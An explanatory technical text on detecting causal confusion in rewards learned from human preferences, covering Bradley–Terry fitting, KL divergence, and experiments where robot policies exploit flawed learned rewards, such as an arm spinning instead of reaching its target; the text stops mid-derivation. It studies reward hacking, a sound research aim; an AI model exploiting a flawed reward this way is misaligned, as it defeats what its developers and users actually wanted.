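# Testing a learned reward for causal confusion by optimising a policy against it and comparing predicted with true reward

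## Rewards learned from preferences, and how they come to rely on the wrong features

A learned reward, or reward model, is a function that scores an AI system's behaviour. To fit it to human preferences, developers ask people to pick the better of two pieces of behaviour, and train a neural network to give the chosen piece the higher score. They then train the AI system to maximise that score. A learned reward is causally confused when its score depends on features that merely accompanied good behaviour in the examples, instead of the features that made the behaviour good.

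A reward with this fault can still rank new examples almost perfectly, so ordinary accuracy checks tend to miss it. To expose the fault with the optimisation test, a researcher trains a system against the learned reward, then scores the result with both the learned reward and the true reward, which is the objective the learned reward should capture. If the system scores high on the learned reward but low on the true reward, the learned reward is probably faulty.

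### Policies, trajectories and returns

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. At each step, the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. A policy is the rule that maps each state to an action, or to a probability for each possible action. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as the simplest case. The state is the room temperature, the action is to switch the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 when the room is within two degrees of the target and 0 otherwise. One policy is to switch the heater on below 70°F and off above it.

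Running a policy for a full episode produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions in that episode. The sum of the rewards along a trajectory is its return, though many set-ups give later rewards less weight. Training changes the policy to raise the expected return, so a behaviour that does not affect the return makes no difference to training.

The thermostat's reward fits on one line of code, but the rewards for most tasks are harder to write. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) gave the example of a robot scrambling an egg. Nobody knows how to define success at this task as a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a rough formula often produces behaviour that scores well but isn't what people wanted. They asked people to compare video clips one to two seconds long, fitted a reward network to the answers, and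 trained policies on the network's output. Simulated robots and Atari game players learned most of the tasks with human feedback on less than 1% of their interactions with the environment. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip with about an hour of human time.

Developers now use the same method to train language models. The policy is the language model, the state is the user's prompt, and the action is the whole reply, which ends the episode.

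### From comparisons to scores

The step from choices to scores usually goes through the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Lambert reports that most preference tuning of language models relies on it. Write $r(\tau)$ for the sum of rewards along a trajectory $\tau$. The probability that a person prefers trajectory $B$ to trajectory $A$ is then

$$P(B \succ A) = \frac{e^{r(\tau_B)}}{e^{r(\tau_A)} + e^{r(\tau_B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(\tau_B) - r(\tau_A))}}.$$

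If two trajectories have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring one's chance to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how likely one is to beat the other.

To fit the reward, the researcher trains a network that takes a state and an action and returns a number. For each recorded comparison, the researcher uses the network to score every step of both trajectories and sums the scores for each one. The formula turns the difference between the two sums into a probability for the choice the person made, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that probability. The loss is 0.31 if the preferred trajectory's sum is higher by 1, and 1.31 if it is lower by 1. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the total loss over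 all comparisons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes this as logistic regression on differences in reward.

The same text treats the Bradley–Terry model as a local approximation and does not claim that human values reduce to a single number. The score represents whatever the judges were responding to in the sample they saw. Christiano and colleagues found that the formula alone fits human judges badly when the scores are far apart, because people make mistakes at a constant rate however obvious the answer is. They therefore assumed that one judgement in ten is random.

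Only differences in score enter the formula, so adding the same constant to every trajectory's score changes no prediction. The zero point of a learned reward is therefore arbitrary, and a score of 45 means little unless it is compared with the score the same function gives another policy. Each label also conveys little, because it records which trajectory was preferred but not why. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) argues that this sparse, binary feedback makes preference learning especially vulnerable to causal confusion, and proposes that people also state their reasons.

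The standard check on a fitted reward is held-out accuracy, the share of unseen preference pairs, drawn in the same way as the training pairs, that the learned reward orders correctly. In the main study of causal confusion in this setting, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He et al., 2022), the largest training set held 52,326 pairs, every possible pairing of 324 trajectories. The test set held the 1,770 pairings of 60 other trajectories. The network had never seen those 60, so it could not score well by memorising.

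The training and held-out sets both came from running an expert policy with varying amounts of random action mixed in. High held-out accuracy is therefore evidence that the reward works on behaviour of that kind, but little evidence that it works on behaviour this procedure would rarely produce. Accuracy also measures only whether the reward ranks each pair correctly, so a reward can get the size of every difference wrong without lowering its accuracy.

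### Causal features, nuisance features and missing causes

Tien and colleagues describe the problem with a causal diagram. Some features of the state and action, $x$, determine the true reward. The true reward determines which trajectory a person prefers, apart from noise and bias in the person's answers. Other features, $z$, are nuisance features, which have no effect on the true reward. The reward network receives $x$ and $z$ together, with nothing to distinguish them, and must learn from the preference labels which features affect the true reward.

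In Reacher, one of their tasks, a simulated arm with two joints has to bring its tip to a target. The true reward depends on the distance between tip and target and on the effort that the joints exert. The network's inputs also include nuisance features, namely the arm's joint angles, its angular velocities and the target's coordinates.

A nuisance feature does harm only if it correlates with the true reward in the data. The correlation can arise because both share a cause, or because of how the examples were collected. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (Chen, Toyer and Shkurti, 2024) illustrates the second case with a small grid world in which an agent carries a glass of water to a goal cell. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when it stops. In recordings where the agent goes straight to the goal and halts, still water strongly predicts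 success, but the agent can also make the water settle by standing still anywhere else.

Rewards for language models are usually suspected of relying on the length and style of a reply. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) draws the same kind of diagram for this case and states that a sound reward should have causal invariance, meaning that the score should not change when only the non-causal attributes of a reply change.

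Sometimes a feature that affects the preferences is missing from the network's inputs. Tien and colleagues denote such features $u$. In their Feeding task, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a patient's mouth, and the preferences depend partly on whether the food arrives. If the inputs leave out the food, the network can still predict many of the preferences from other inputs, such as the distance between spoon and mouth, because in the data the patient is usually fed when the spoon is at the mouth. More data of the same kind will not supply the missing variable.

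The idea of causal confusion came from imitation learning, in which a policy copies an expert's recorded actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a driving policy that learned to brake only when the dashboard brake light was already on. Such a policy can match the expert on held-out recordings and still fail on the road, where its own actions determine its next observations.

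### Misidentification, confusion and misgeneralisation

Reward misidentification is an observed pattern and causal confusion is one explanation of it, though writers often conflate the two. Tien and colleagues define reward misidentification as a learned reward having low test error but leading to poor true reward when a policy is optimised against it. Anyone who can measure the true reward can check for this without examining the network's internals. To support causal confusion as the explanation, a researcher has to show which inputs the learned reward depends on.

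Tien and colleagues say the sources of misidentification "can vary widely": a variable may matter in one context but not in another, or the network may combine the right variables in the wrong way. Their Feeding task is an example. Almost every training trajectory approached the patient's face from the front, and the network learned to reward a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth, whereas the true reward depends on the absolute distance. The two agree in front of the face. Behind the head, the signed difference keeps falling as the spoon moves away from the mouth, so the predicted reward keeps rising. The spoon's position relative to the mouth is a real cause of the true reward, so deleting every nuisance feature from the input would not fix this fault. One can still call it causal confusion, because signed distance correlates with the quantity that matters, but the term then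 covers more than a network misled by an irrelevant input.

A learned reward can also rely on a correlate of the cause without doing visible damage, if the optimised policy never reaches a situation where the two diverge.

Goal misgeneralisation is a different failure, in which the reward is correct but the policy learns the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on CoinRun, a video game, and rewarded them only for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent mostly ignored it and ran skilfully to the right-hand end. It had learned to move right because doing so led to just as much reward in training. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

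In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use the term only for systems that keep their skills but pursue the wrong goal despite correct feedback. An agent that just gets stuck in unfamiliar surroundings does not qualify. They contrast goal misgeneralization with specification gaming, in which the designer's reward is flawed. A misidentified reward is closer to specification gaming because the policy does what the reward favours, although here the flaw comes from the data.

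The score under the training reward distinguishes the two failures. A policy that optimises a misidentified reward scores high on the reward it was trained on, while the CoinRun agent scores low once the coin has moved. Both failures can occur in one system. As Chen and colleagues also point out, both arise because two features occurred together in training and nothing in training favoured the right one.

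### Distribution shift and KL divergence

A learned reward that relies on the wrong feature does no harm while that feature stays correlated with the right one. The correlation breaks under distribution shift, which here means the difference between the behaviour the reward was trained on and the behaviour of the optimised policy. Optimisation tends to produce this shift by itself, because it pushes the policy towards the highest predicted reward. That may lie in states the training trajectories seldom visited, where few comparisons constrained the network's output.

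Researchers commonly measure the size of the shift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same set of outcomes it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

The KL divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is the average, over outcomes drawn from $P$, of the logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's probability under $P$ to its probability under $Q$. It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as $P$ puts more weight on outcomes that are rare under $Q$.

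Suppose that in the training data for a feeding robot, the spoon is in front of the patient's face 99% of the time and behind the head 1% of the time, and that an optimised policy splits its time equally between the two positions. With natural logarithms, the divergence of the policy from the data is $0.5 \ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 \ln(0.5/0.01) \approx 1.61$. The first term is negative, and the second is positive because the policy spends fifty times as much time behind the head. Swapping the two distributions gives about 0.64, so the measure depends on direction. If the training data contained no behind-the-head states, the divergence of the policy from the data would be infinite.

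Real robots have too many possible states to tabulate the probabilities. Tien and colleagues instead trained a classifier to distinguish state–action pairs in the reward's training data from those the optimised policy produced. They used the classifier's output to estimate the divergence in each direction and reported the sum. A large value means that the policy's behaviour differs from the training data, but not necessarily that it is worse, because a policy that outperforms every training trajectory also moves away from them.

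In work on language models, the same formula usually compares the replies of the model being trained with those of the model it started from instead. Developers often subtract a multiple of this divergence from the reward. Lambert explains that this keeps the model near its starting point and limits how far it can optimise a flawed reward.

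## How the test is run and how its result is read

In the optimisation test, the researcher trains one policy on the learned reward and a reference policy on the true reward, then scores both policies with both rewards, giving four scores. A low true-reward score for the first policy is weak evidence on its own that the learned reward is wrong, because training can fail for unrelated reasons. The other three scores help distinguish a wrong reward from a failed training run. Tien and colleagues ran this version of the test on simulated robots and a lunar-landing game.

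### The procedure

The test requires a true reward that a computer can evaluate, so Tien and colleagues chose tasks whose designers had already written the reward as a formula. They used the formula to label the preference pairs and score the finished policies, but never gave it to the policy under test during training.

The expert that supplied the training trajectories acted at random with a probability of 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1 at each step. Besides the set of 52,326 pairs, the researchers built sets of 780 and 7,140 pairs. In each pair, they labelled the trajectory with the higher true return as preferred. They trained a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 units, and stopped when the loss on a separate validation set had not improved for ten passes through the data.

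The next step is to compare accuracy on the training pairs with accuracy on held-out pairs. In Reacher, the task with the two-jointed arm, training accuracy was 95.4% and held-out accuracy was 96.6%. High and similar figures rule out both memorisation and a network too small for the task, so a later failure must have another cause.

The researcher then freezes the learned reward's weights. Christiano and colleagues updated the reward and policy side by side, sending clips of the newest behaviour to human judges, and found that this kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned reward. Freezing the reward deliberately removes that protection. It also lets the researcher test whether the finished reward can train a policy from scratch. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues argue in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) that evaluations of jointly trained policies may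 not show this.

The next step is to train one policy on the frozen learned reward and another on the true reward. Tien and colleagues trained each policy for one million steps and averaged the results over three random seeds. They used two standard reinforcement learning algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) for Reacher and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) for the two tasks in which a robot assists a patient. Finally, they scored each policy with both rewards and recorded how often it completed the task.

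The test requires two full training runs per seed. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) rejects this kind of evaluation because training any policy in its environments takes a lot of compute and finding an optimal one is intractable.

### Measuring how far the policy has moved

The four scores show whether the learned reward fails under optimisation. The KL divergence shows how far the optimised policy has moved from the reward's training data. A classifier with three hidden layers of 128 units estimates this divergence. To train it, Tien and colleagues sampled 50 trajectories from each source, split them into training and validation sets, and broke them into single observation–action pairs.

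Such a classifier, or discriminator, can estimate a KL divergence because of what its output converges to. Let $p$ be the density of an observation–action pair in the reward's training data, $q$ its density under the optimised policy, and $d$ the classifier's raw output for that pair, with positive values meaning "from the policy". The expected loss at that pair is

$$q \log(1 + e^{-d}) + p \log(1 + e^{d}).$$

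Setting the derivative with respect to $d$ to zero gives $e^{d} = q/p$, so the best possible output is $d = \log(q/p)$. The KL divergence is an average of this log ratio, so averaging $d$ over pairs from the policy gives $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p)$, and averaging $-d$ over pairs from the training data gives $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q)$. Their sum is the symmetric KL divergence. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) sets out the derivation.

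In the feeding robot example, the spoon is behind the patient's head 1% of the time in the data and 50% of the time under the optimised policy. An ideal classifier therefore outputs $\ln(0.5/0.01) \approx 3.91$ for a spoon behind the head and $\ln(0.5/0.99) \approx -0.68$ for a spoon in front. The averages match the two divergences worked out earlier, 1.61 and 0.64, which sum to the symmetric divergence of 2.25.

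Estimates are rougher in practice. Successive steps of one trajectory resemble each other, so 50 trajectories provide far less independent evidence than thousands of independent steps would. If the policy's behaviour hardly overlaps with the data, the classifier's optimal output grows without limit, and the estimate then depends largely on how long the researcher trained the classifier and how strongly they regularised it. The estimate is most useful for comparing rewards on the same task. In the Feeding task, it was 4.7 for a learned reward that could observe the food and 45.7 for one that could not.

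### Why predicted and true reward cannot be subtracted

The difference between the optimised policy's predicted and true reward is not a meaningful measure of error, because the learned reward's zero point is arbitrary. For the Reacher policy, the predicted reward is 44.988 and the true reward is −42.716, a difference of 87.704. Subtracting 100 from every trajectory's learned score would change that difference to −12.296.

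More data would not remove the problem. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what unlimited comparisons between full trajectories would reveal. If judges make errors exactly as the Bradley–Terry formula assumes, the comparisons determine the scale of the returns but not their offset. The errors reveal the scale because judges misorder two trajectories more often when their returns are close. If judges never make errors, the comparisons don't determine the scale either. Tien and colleagues used error-free labels in their main experiments, so their data determined neither.

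The Reacher results show the effect. The reference policy has a true reward of −5.560. The three learned rewards, fitted to 780, 7,140 and 52,326 pairs, give this policy scores of −6.002, −14.936 and 3.395.

Developers have rescaled learned rewards when training policies on them. Christiano and colleagues rescaled theirs to zero mean and a constant standard deviation. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) repeated the rescaling every 100,000 steps, with a standard deviation of 0.05 chosen by trial and error. Rescaling makes training more stable, but it does not convert the learned reward into units of true reward.

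The order in which one reward ranks two policies does survive. Write $\hat{J}$ for predicted reward, $J$ for true reward, $\hat{\pi}$ for the policy trained on the learned reward and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ for the reference policy. The evidence against a learned reward is an inversion:

$$\hat{J}(\hat{\pi}) > \hat{J}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad \text{and} \quad J(\hat{\pi}) < J(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

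Each inequality compares two scores from the same function, so neither the offset nor the scale affects it. However, if episodes can end early, a constant added to every step favours longer episodes and can reverse the first inequality. In such tasks, the researcher should compare episodes of equal length or fix how the reward treats termination.

One can measure the size of the damage using true reward alone. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024), a study of language models, divides the gain in true reward from training on the learned reward by the gain from training on the true reward, with the same starting policy and settings. A ratio of 1 means that the learned reward worked as well as the true one, 0 means that training on it brought no improvement, and a negative value means that it made the policy worse. The ratio measures how much improvement was lost,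 but doesn't show whether the learned reward or the optimiser caused the loss.

### Four readings

Held-out accuracy and the two orderings together lead to one of four readings.

| Held-out accuracy | Higher predicted reward | Higher true reward | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Either policy | Either policy | Poor fit |
| High | Reference policy | Usually the reference policy | Failed optimiser |
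| High | Optimised policy | Reference policy | Wrong reward |
| High | Optimised policy, or a tie | Optimised policy, or a tie | No fault found at this strength of optimisation |

No fixed threshold separates low accuracy from high, and the gap between training and held-out accuracy is often more informative than the held-out accuracy alone. In Itch Scratching, where a robot must scratch a spot on a patient's arm, the reward learned from the smallest dataset scored 97.4% on training pairs and 86.9% on held-out pairs. The policy failed almost completely, but too little data could explain that. With the largest dataset, the scores were 95.4% and 92.8% and the policy still failed, which is much stronger evidence that the reward was wrong.

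If the reference policy has a higher predicted reward than the optimised policy, the optimiser has failed to find a behaviour that scores at least as well as the reference. The researcher has then learned little about what behaviour the learned reward leads to, and should tune the training and run it again.

A learned reward can still be wrong when the policy optimised against it also scores well on the true reward. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with three outcomes. The user ranks A above B above C, but the learned reward is highest for A, then C, then B. The optimised policy goes to A, which is best under both rewards. If A later becomes unreachable, optimising the same learned reward leads to C, the worst outcome for the user. A fault can also grow while the success rate rises. *CriticHack* (2026) reports robot policies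 that succeeded more often with training but also acted on the wrong object more often.

A policy can beat the reference policy on both predicted and true reward, and this is a good result. Christiano and colleagues found that, on some tasks, policies trained on human feedback beat policies trained on the real reward, possibly because the learned reward gave more useful guidance along the way.

### Results on the robot tasks

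Tien and colleagues obtained these results with 52,326 training pairs. Each cell under "predicted", "true" and "success" lists the optimised policy's value first and the reference policy's second.

| Task | Accuracy on unseen pairs | Predicted reward | True reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 44.988 / 3.395 | −42.716 / −5.560 | 10.0% / 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.152 / 124.016 | −27.432 / 128.933 | 60.3% / 99.0% |
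| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 16.588 / 10.282 | −47.190 / 248.397 | 1.3% / 97.0% |
| Lunar Lander | 94.3% | −1.375 / −6.307 | −747.081 / 178.617 | not defined |
| HalfCheetah | 99.7% (validation set) | 190.574 / 815.975 | 1,236.655 / 3,446.618 | 33.0% / 86.0% |

In the first four rows, accuracy is high, but the optimised policy has a higher predicted reward and a lower true reward than the reference policy. This inversion indicates that the learned reward is wrong.

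The Reacher policy folds its arm and spins very fast. The true reward does not depend on joint speed, but the learned reward gives the spinning arm 44.988 and the policy that usually reaches the target 3.395. The same learned reward correctly ranks a test trajectory in which the arm only folds below one in which it reaches the target. The network therefore ranks familiar behaviour well but overrates spinning, which the expert and its randomised versions did not produce. Tien and colleagues traced the error to a slight correlation between joint speed and true reward in the training data.

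The success rate alone understates the failure in Feeding. The robot still fed the patient in 60.3% of episodes, but its true reward was 156 points below the reference. The true reward also depends on food that hits the patient and force on the patient's body, so a robot can complete the task and still do it badly. In Itch Scratching, the policy turned the last section of the robot's arm in circles while keeping the tool near the itch. Its lead in predicted reward was only 6.3 points, but the learned rewards have unrelated scales, so a smaller lead in one task does not mean a smaller fault.

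In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, by contrast, the optimised policy scores 190.574 under the learned reward it was trained on, while the reference policy scores 815.975 under the same reward. According to the table, this pattern indicates that the optimiser failed. Tien and colleagues concluded that the learned reward was more or less aligned with the true one, and expected better-tuned training to produce a good runner. They attribute the alignment to the simplicity of the true reward, which depends almost entirely on forward speed, one of the network's inputs.

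The four numbers don't fully support that conclusion. They show only that the learned reward correctly ranks one good runner above one mediocre runner. A stronger optimiser might still find a third behaviour with a predicted reward above 815.975 and a low true reward. Until someone runs a stronger optimiser, we won't know whether the learned reward is causally confused.

The test gives different results on the same task when the reward is fitted to less data. With 780 pairs, the result was a clear inversion: the optimised policy had the higher predicted reward, 1,608 against 1,101, but the lower true reward, 1,627 against 3,447. With 7,140 pairs, the predicted rewards were almost level, at 684 against 676, and the optimised policy's true reward rose to 2,968. This is strictly also an inversion, but a lead of about 1% in predicted reward is too small to support a conclusion.

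### Is the reward at fault, or the optimiser?

The standard objection to judging a reward by the policy it produces is that a bad policy can result from either a bad reward or poor optimisation. Gleave and colleagues call this evaluation the rollout method, and note that it makes a good reward look bad whenever the reinforcement learning algorithm fails to optimise it. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) raises the same problem, as do Wen and colleagues for language models. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023), in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, add that the result may depend on many incidental choices, including the algorithm, the policy network's architecture, the computing budget and other training settings, and that it is unclear which of these matter most.

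The objection is correct about a test that looks only at the optimised policy's behaviour or true reward, since the HalfCheetah and Reacher policies are both bad by those measures. Scoring each policy with both the learned and true rewards distinguishes them. The HalfCheetah policy also scores badly under the learned reward, while the Reacher policy, which spins the arm, scores extremely well under it.

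An inversion occurs when the learned reward ranks one policy above another and the true reward ranks them the other way round. This is an error in the learned reward however poor the optimiser was, and it would be the same error if an engineer had written the spinning policy by hand. Further training might raise the optimised policy's predicted reward, but it could not correct the ranking of the two existing policies. A weak reference policy doesn't undermine the finding either, since it only makes the reference easier to beat on true reward. The Reacher reference missed the target in 17% of episodes, and the spinning arm still did far worse.

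An inversion does not prove that every optimiser would end with a bad policy. Suppose that a third Reacher policy touches the target every time and has a predicted reward of 60. A better algorithm would find it, and the learned reward would then yield a good robot despite ranking the other two policies in the wrong order. Tien and colleagues define reward misidentification by the result of optimisation, so in this case the verdict would depend on the optimiser. Their results make a missed good policy unlikely as a general explanation, because Reacher, Feeding, Itch Scratching and Lunar Lander each showed an inversion at all three dataset sizes, and both SAC and PPO produced inversions.

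The failed-optimiser reading is less certain, because a faulty reward can itself cause the optimiser to fail. In HalfCheetah, a policy trained on the true reward reached a true reward of 3,447, while one trained on the learned reward with the same training budget reached 1,237. The learned reward may have been harder to optimise for a harmless reason, such as its scale, to which deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive, or because it had a misleading slope that trapped the policy early.

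A planning experiment illustrates both difficulties. In *Goodhart in the Planner*, Bakshi and Bose (2026) replaced policy training with search. At every step, their planner generated 256 variations on the plan of a policy copied from recorded behaviour, scored each with a learned reward, and executed the first action of a weighted average of these plans. A temperature setting controlled how strongly the highest-scoring plans dominated the average, which let them adjust the strength of optimisation directly. As a control, they ran the same planner with the true reward.

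On HalfCheetah, changing from gentle to hard search lowered true reward from 480 to 262 when the planner used the learned reward, and raised it from 884 to 980 when it used the true reward. The planner could benefit from harder search, so the learned reward caused the drop. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, harder search lowered true reward from 468 to 356 with the learned reward, and by even more, from 575 to 396, with the true reward. The planner looked only 20 steps ahead, and under hard search the robot usually toppled before the episode ended. Without the control run using the true reward, a researcher would have blamed the learned reward for a drop that happens with either reward.

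On a task in which a robot arm slides a plate, hard search with the learned reward achieved a true reward of 436, compared with 1,139 when it used the true reward. The predicted reward for the episode also fell. Bakshi and Bose suggest that the planner kept choosing plans whose high scores did not last when it replanned at the next step. From predicted reward alone, the optimiser would seem to have failed, although it worked well with the true reward. A result that looks like optimiser failure should therefore lead to another run with different settings, not to the conclusion that the reward is sound.

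### Algorithm, budget and seeds

A finding of no fault depends most on how hard the optimiser searched. In one of Bakshi and Bose's experiments, a person compared 300 pairs of clips of a robot arm opening a drawer, and the reward fitted to these labels reached a held-out accuracy of 97%. The robot opened the drawer in all 20 runs under gentle search, but in none when the search was strengthened by setting the temperature to 0.1 or lower. A researcher who tested only the gentle setting would have missed the fault. A report of a passed test should therefore state the algorithm and the search budget, and preferably give results at several search strengths.

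The choice of algorithm matters even at a similar budget. On the plate-sliding task, the standard planner still succeeded in 15 of 20 runs under hard search. The cross-entropy method, which repeatedly samples plans and concentrates on the best of them, succeeded in none of 10. It had been the strongest optimiser when given the true reward. Wen and colleagues found a milder dependence on the algorithm in language models. They optimised the same reward models with best-of-n, which generates several replies and keeps the one with the highest score, and with PPO, which changes the language model's weights. The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the resulting policy's performance was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, the more aggressive method.

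Three seeds are few for deep reinforcement learning, which Casper and colleagues describe as unstable and often highly sensitive to its starting point. Tien and colleagues report averages without a measure of spread, so a reader cannot tell whether every seed produced an inversion or one extreme run dominated the mean. This matters little for Reacher with the largest dataset, because the success rates of 10.0% and 82.7% agree with the rewards, and one extreme run cannot dominate an average success rate. It matters much more for HalfCheetah with 7,140 pairs, where a different set of seeds could easily reverse a predicted lead of 684 to 676. The twelve inversions are also not independent, since each task compares its three learned rewards with the same reference result.

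The simplest approach is to report the predicted and true reward of both the optimised policy and the reference policy for each seed, then count the seeds in which the optimised policy has higher predicted reward but lower true reward. When the scores are close, the researcher can add seeds. If the optimised policy's predicted reward is well below the reference policy's, the remedy is a longer or better-tuned run, because more seeds would mostly repeat the same failure.

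## Why a reward can pass held-out tests and fail when optimised

Held-out pairs test a learned reward only on the kind of behaviour they contain, while an optimiser searches all the behaviour available to the agent. The difference is easy to calculate in an example with two features.

### A correlate that costs true reward

Suppose the true reward is $x$. In the data, $x$ varies evenly between 0.1 and 0.9, and a nuisance feature $z$ equals $x$ plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. A learned reward of $0.5x + 0.5z$ orders 99.3% of pairs correctly, and its few errors fall on pairs with almost equal $x$.

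Any other positive weights that sum to one do about as well. Even a reward of $z$ alone, which leaves out the true cause, orders 98.6% of pairs correctly. On a test set of 1,770 pairs, the equal-weight reward would make about 12 errors and $z$ alone about 25.

Now an agent chooses $x$ between 0 and 1 and $z$ between 0 and 10, with $x + z/10$ at most 1. At that limit, raising $z$ by 1 means lowering $x$ by 0.1. The learned reward rises by 0.5 from the change in $z$ and falls by only 0.05 from the change in $x$, so the best policy under it sets $x$ to 0 and $z$ to 10.

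| Policy | $x$ | $z$ | Predicted reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best under the learned reward | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Best under the true reward | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

The optimisation test is meant to detect this inversion, which can occur even when $z$ has much less weight than $x$. With weight $b$ on $z$ and $1-b$ on $x$, giving up $x$ increases the predicted reward whenever $b$ exceeds $(1-b)/10$, that is, when $b$ is above 1/11 (about 9%). The reward $0.9x + 0.1z$ orders 99.9% of pairs correctly, but its maximum is still at $z = 10$, where the predicted reward is 1.0, compared with 0.9 for the policy with the best true reward. A reward with a weight of 5% on $z$ is also confused, but its optimum is at $x = 1$, so the test does not detect the confusion.

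If the equal-weight reward stays the same but the agent can set $z$ anywhere from 0 to 1 without penalty, the optimised policy picks $x = 1$ and $z = 1$. Its predicted and true rewards are then both 1. The learned reward is as causally confused as before, but the policy gets the full true reward. If $z$ could rise to 10 without penalty, the policy would end up far outside the training data, with a predicted reward of 5.5, and its true reward would still be 1.

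Optimising a policy against a learned reward reveals causal confusion only where pursuing the correlate lowers the true reward. Whether it does depends on the agent's options as well as on the learned reward, so a learned reward that passes this test in one environment can fail in another where the agent has to trade off the cause against the correlate.

### The right feature in the wrong form

The Feeding robot's learned reward wrongly depends on signed instead of absolute distance. Let $d$ be the spoon's position in centimetres along a line through the mouth, positive in front of the face and negative behind it. The true reward's distance term is proportional to $-|d|$, while the learned reward behaves more like $-d$.

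No comparison between two frontal positions can distinguish the two formulas. Both give 0 at the mouth. Twenty centimetres behind it, the true formula gives −20 and the learned one gives +20, so the learned formula ranks that position above feeding the patient.

The learned reward can score highly even on a test set that contains such positions. Suppose that 1% of test positions lie behind the mouth, with distances distributed as they are in front. About 2% of pairs then have one position on each side, and $-d$ misorders half of them. It also misorders every pair with both positions behind the mouth, but these are only 0.01% of all pairs. Held-out accuracy is therefore 99%, even though the predicted reward is highest as far behind the head as the arm can reach.

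A correct reward would rise as the spoon approached the mouth and fall after the spoon passed it. Tien and colleagues found that the learned reward had a nearly constant slope. The test exposed the error because a spoon that moves past the mouth doesn't feed the person. If the arm could not reach past the mouth, $-d$ and $-|d|$ would be highest at the same position, and the faulty reward would pass the test.

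### How optimisation reweights behaviour

In both examples the agent jumps straight to the maximum. Developers of language models usually optimise less completely, because they subtract a KL penalty. Write $\pi_0$ for the starting policy, $y$ for a piece of behaviour such as a reply, $\hat r(y)$ for its predicted reward and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty. The objective is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0).$$

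The policy that maximises it has an exact formula, which Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derive for language models:

$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\, e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\, e^{\hat r(y)/\beta}.$$

To see why, take the logarithm of this formula and solve for the reward, which gives $\hat r(y) = \beta \log(\pi_\beta(y)/\pi_0(y)) + \beta \log Z$. Substituting this into the objective cancels $\pi_0$ and leaves

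$$\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta).$$

The first term does not depend on $\pi$. The divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi_\beta$, so $\pi_\beta$ is the unique optimum. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives the same proof for distributions over whole trajectories. A policy cannot freely choose its trajectory distribution in an environment with random events, so the formula is an approximation in that case.

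This reweighting is called an exponential tilt. Optimisation multiplies the starting probability of each behaviour by $e^{\hat r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. Adding a constant to every score changes nothing, because dividing by $Z$ cancels it. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$. As $\beta$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring behaviour. Korbak and colleagues point out that this collapse would happen even with a perfect reward.

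The tilt also explains how a held-out test can miss a rare error that then dominates the optimised policy. Suppose the learned reward overrates one reply in 10,000, scoring it 1 point above all the others. At $\beta = 0.1$, the tilt multiplies the probability of such a reply by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, relative to the rest, so its share rises from 0.01% to 69%. If the test pairs come from the starting policy, only about 0.02% of them include such a reply, so a test set of 1,770 pairs would probably contain none.

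### Which behaviour grows first

A class of behaviour, such as all replies that agree with the user, has a starting share $p_0(c)$. Under the tilt its share becomes

$$p_\beta(c) = p_0(c)\,\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{\hat r/\beta} \mid c]}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{\hat r/\beta}]}.$$

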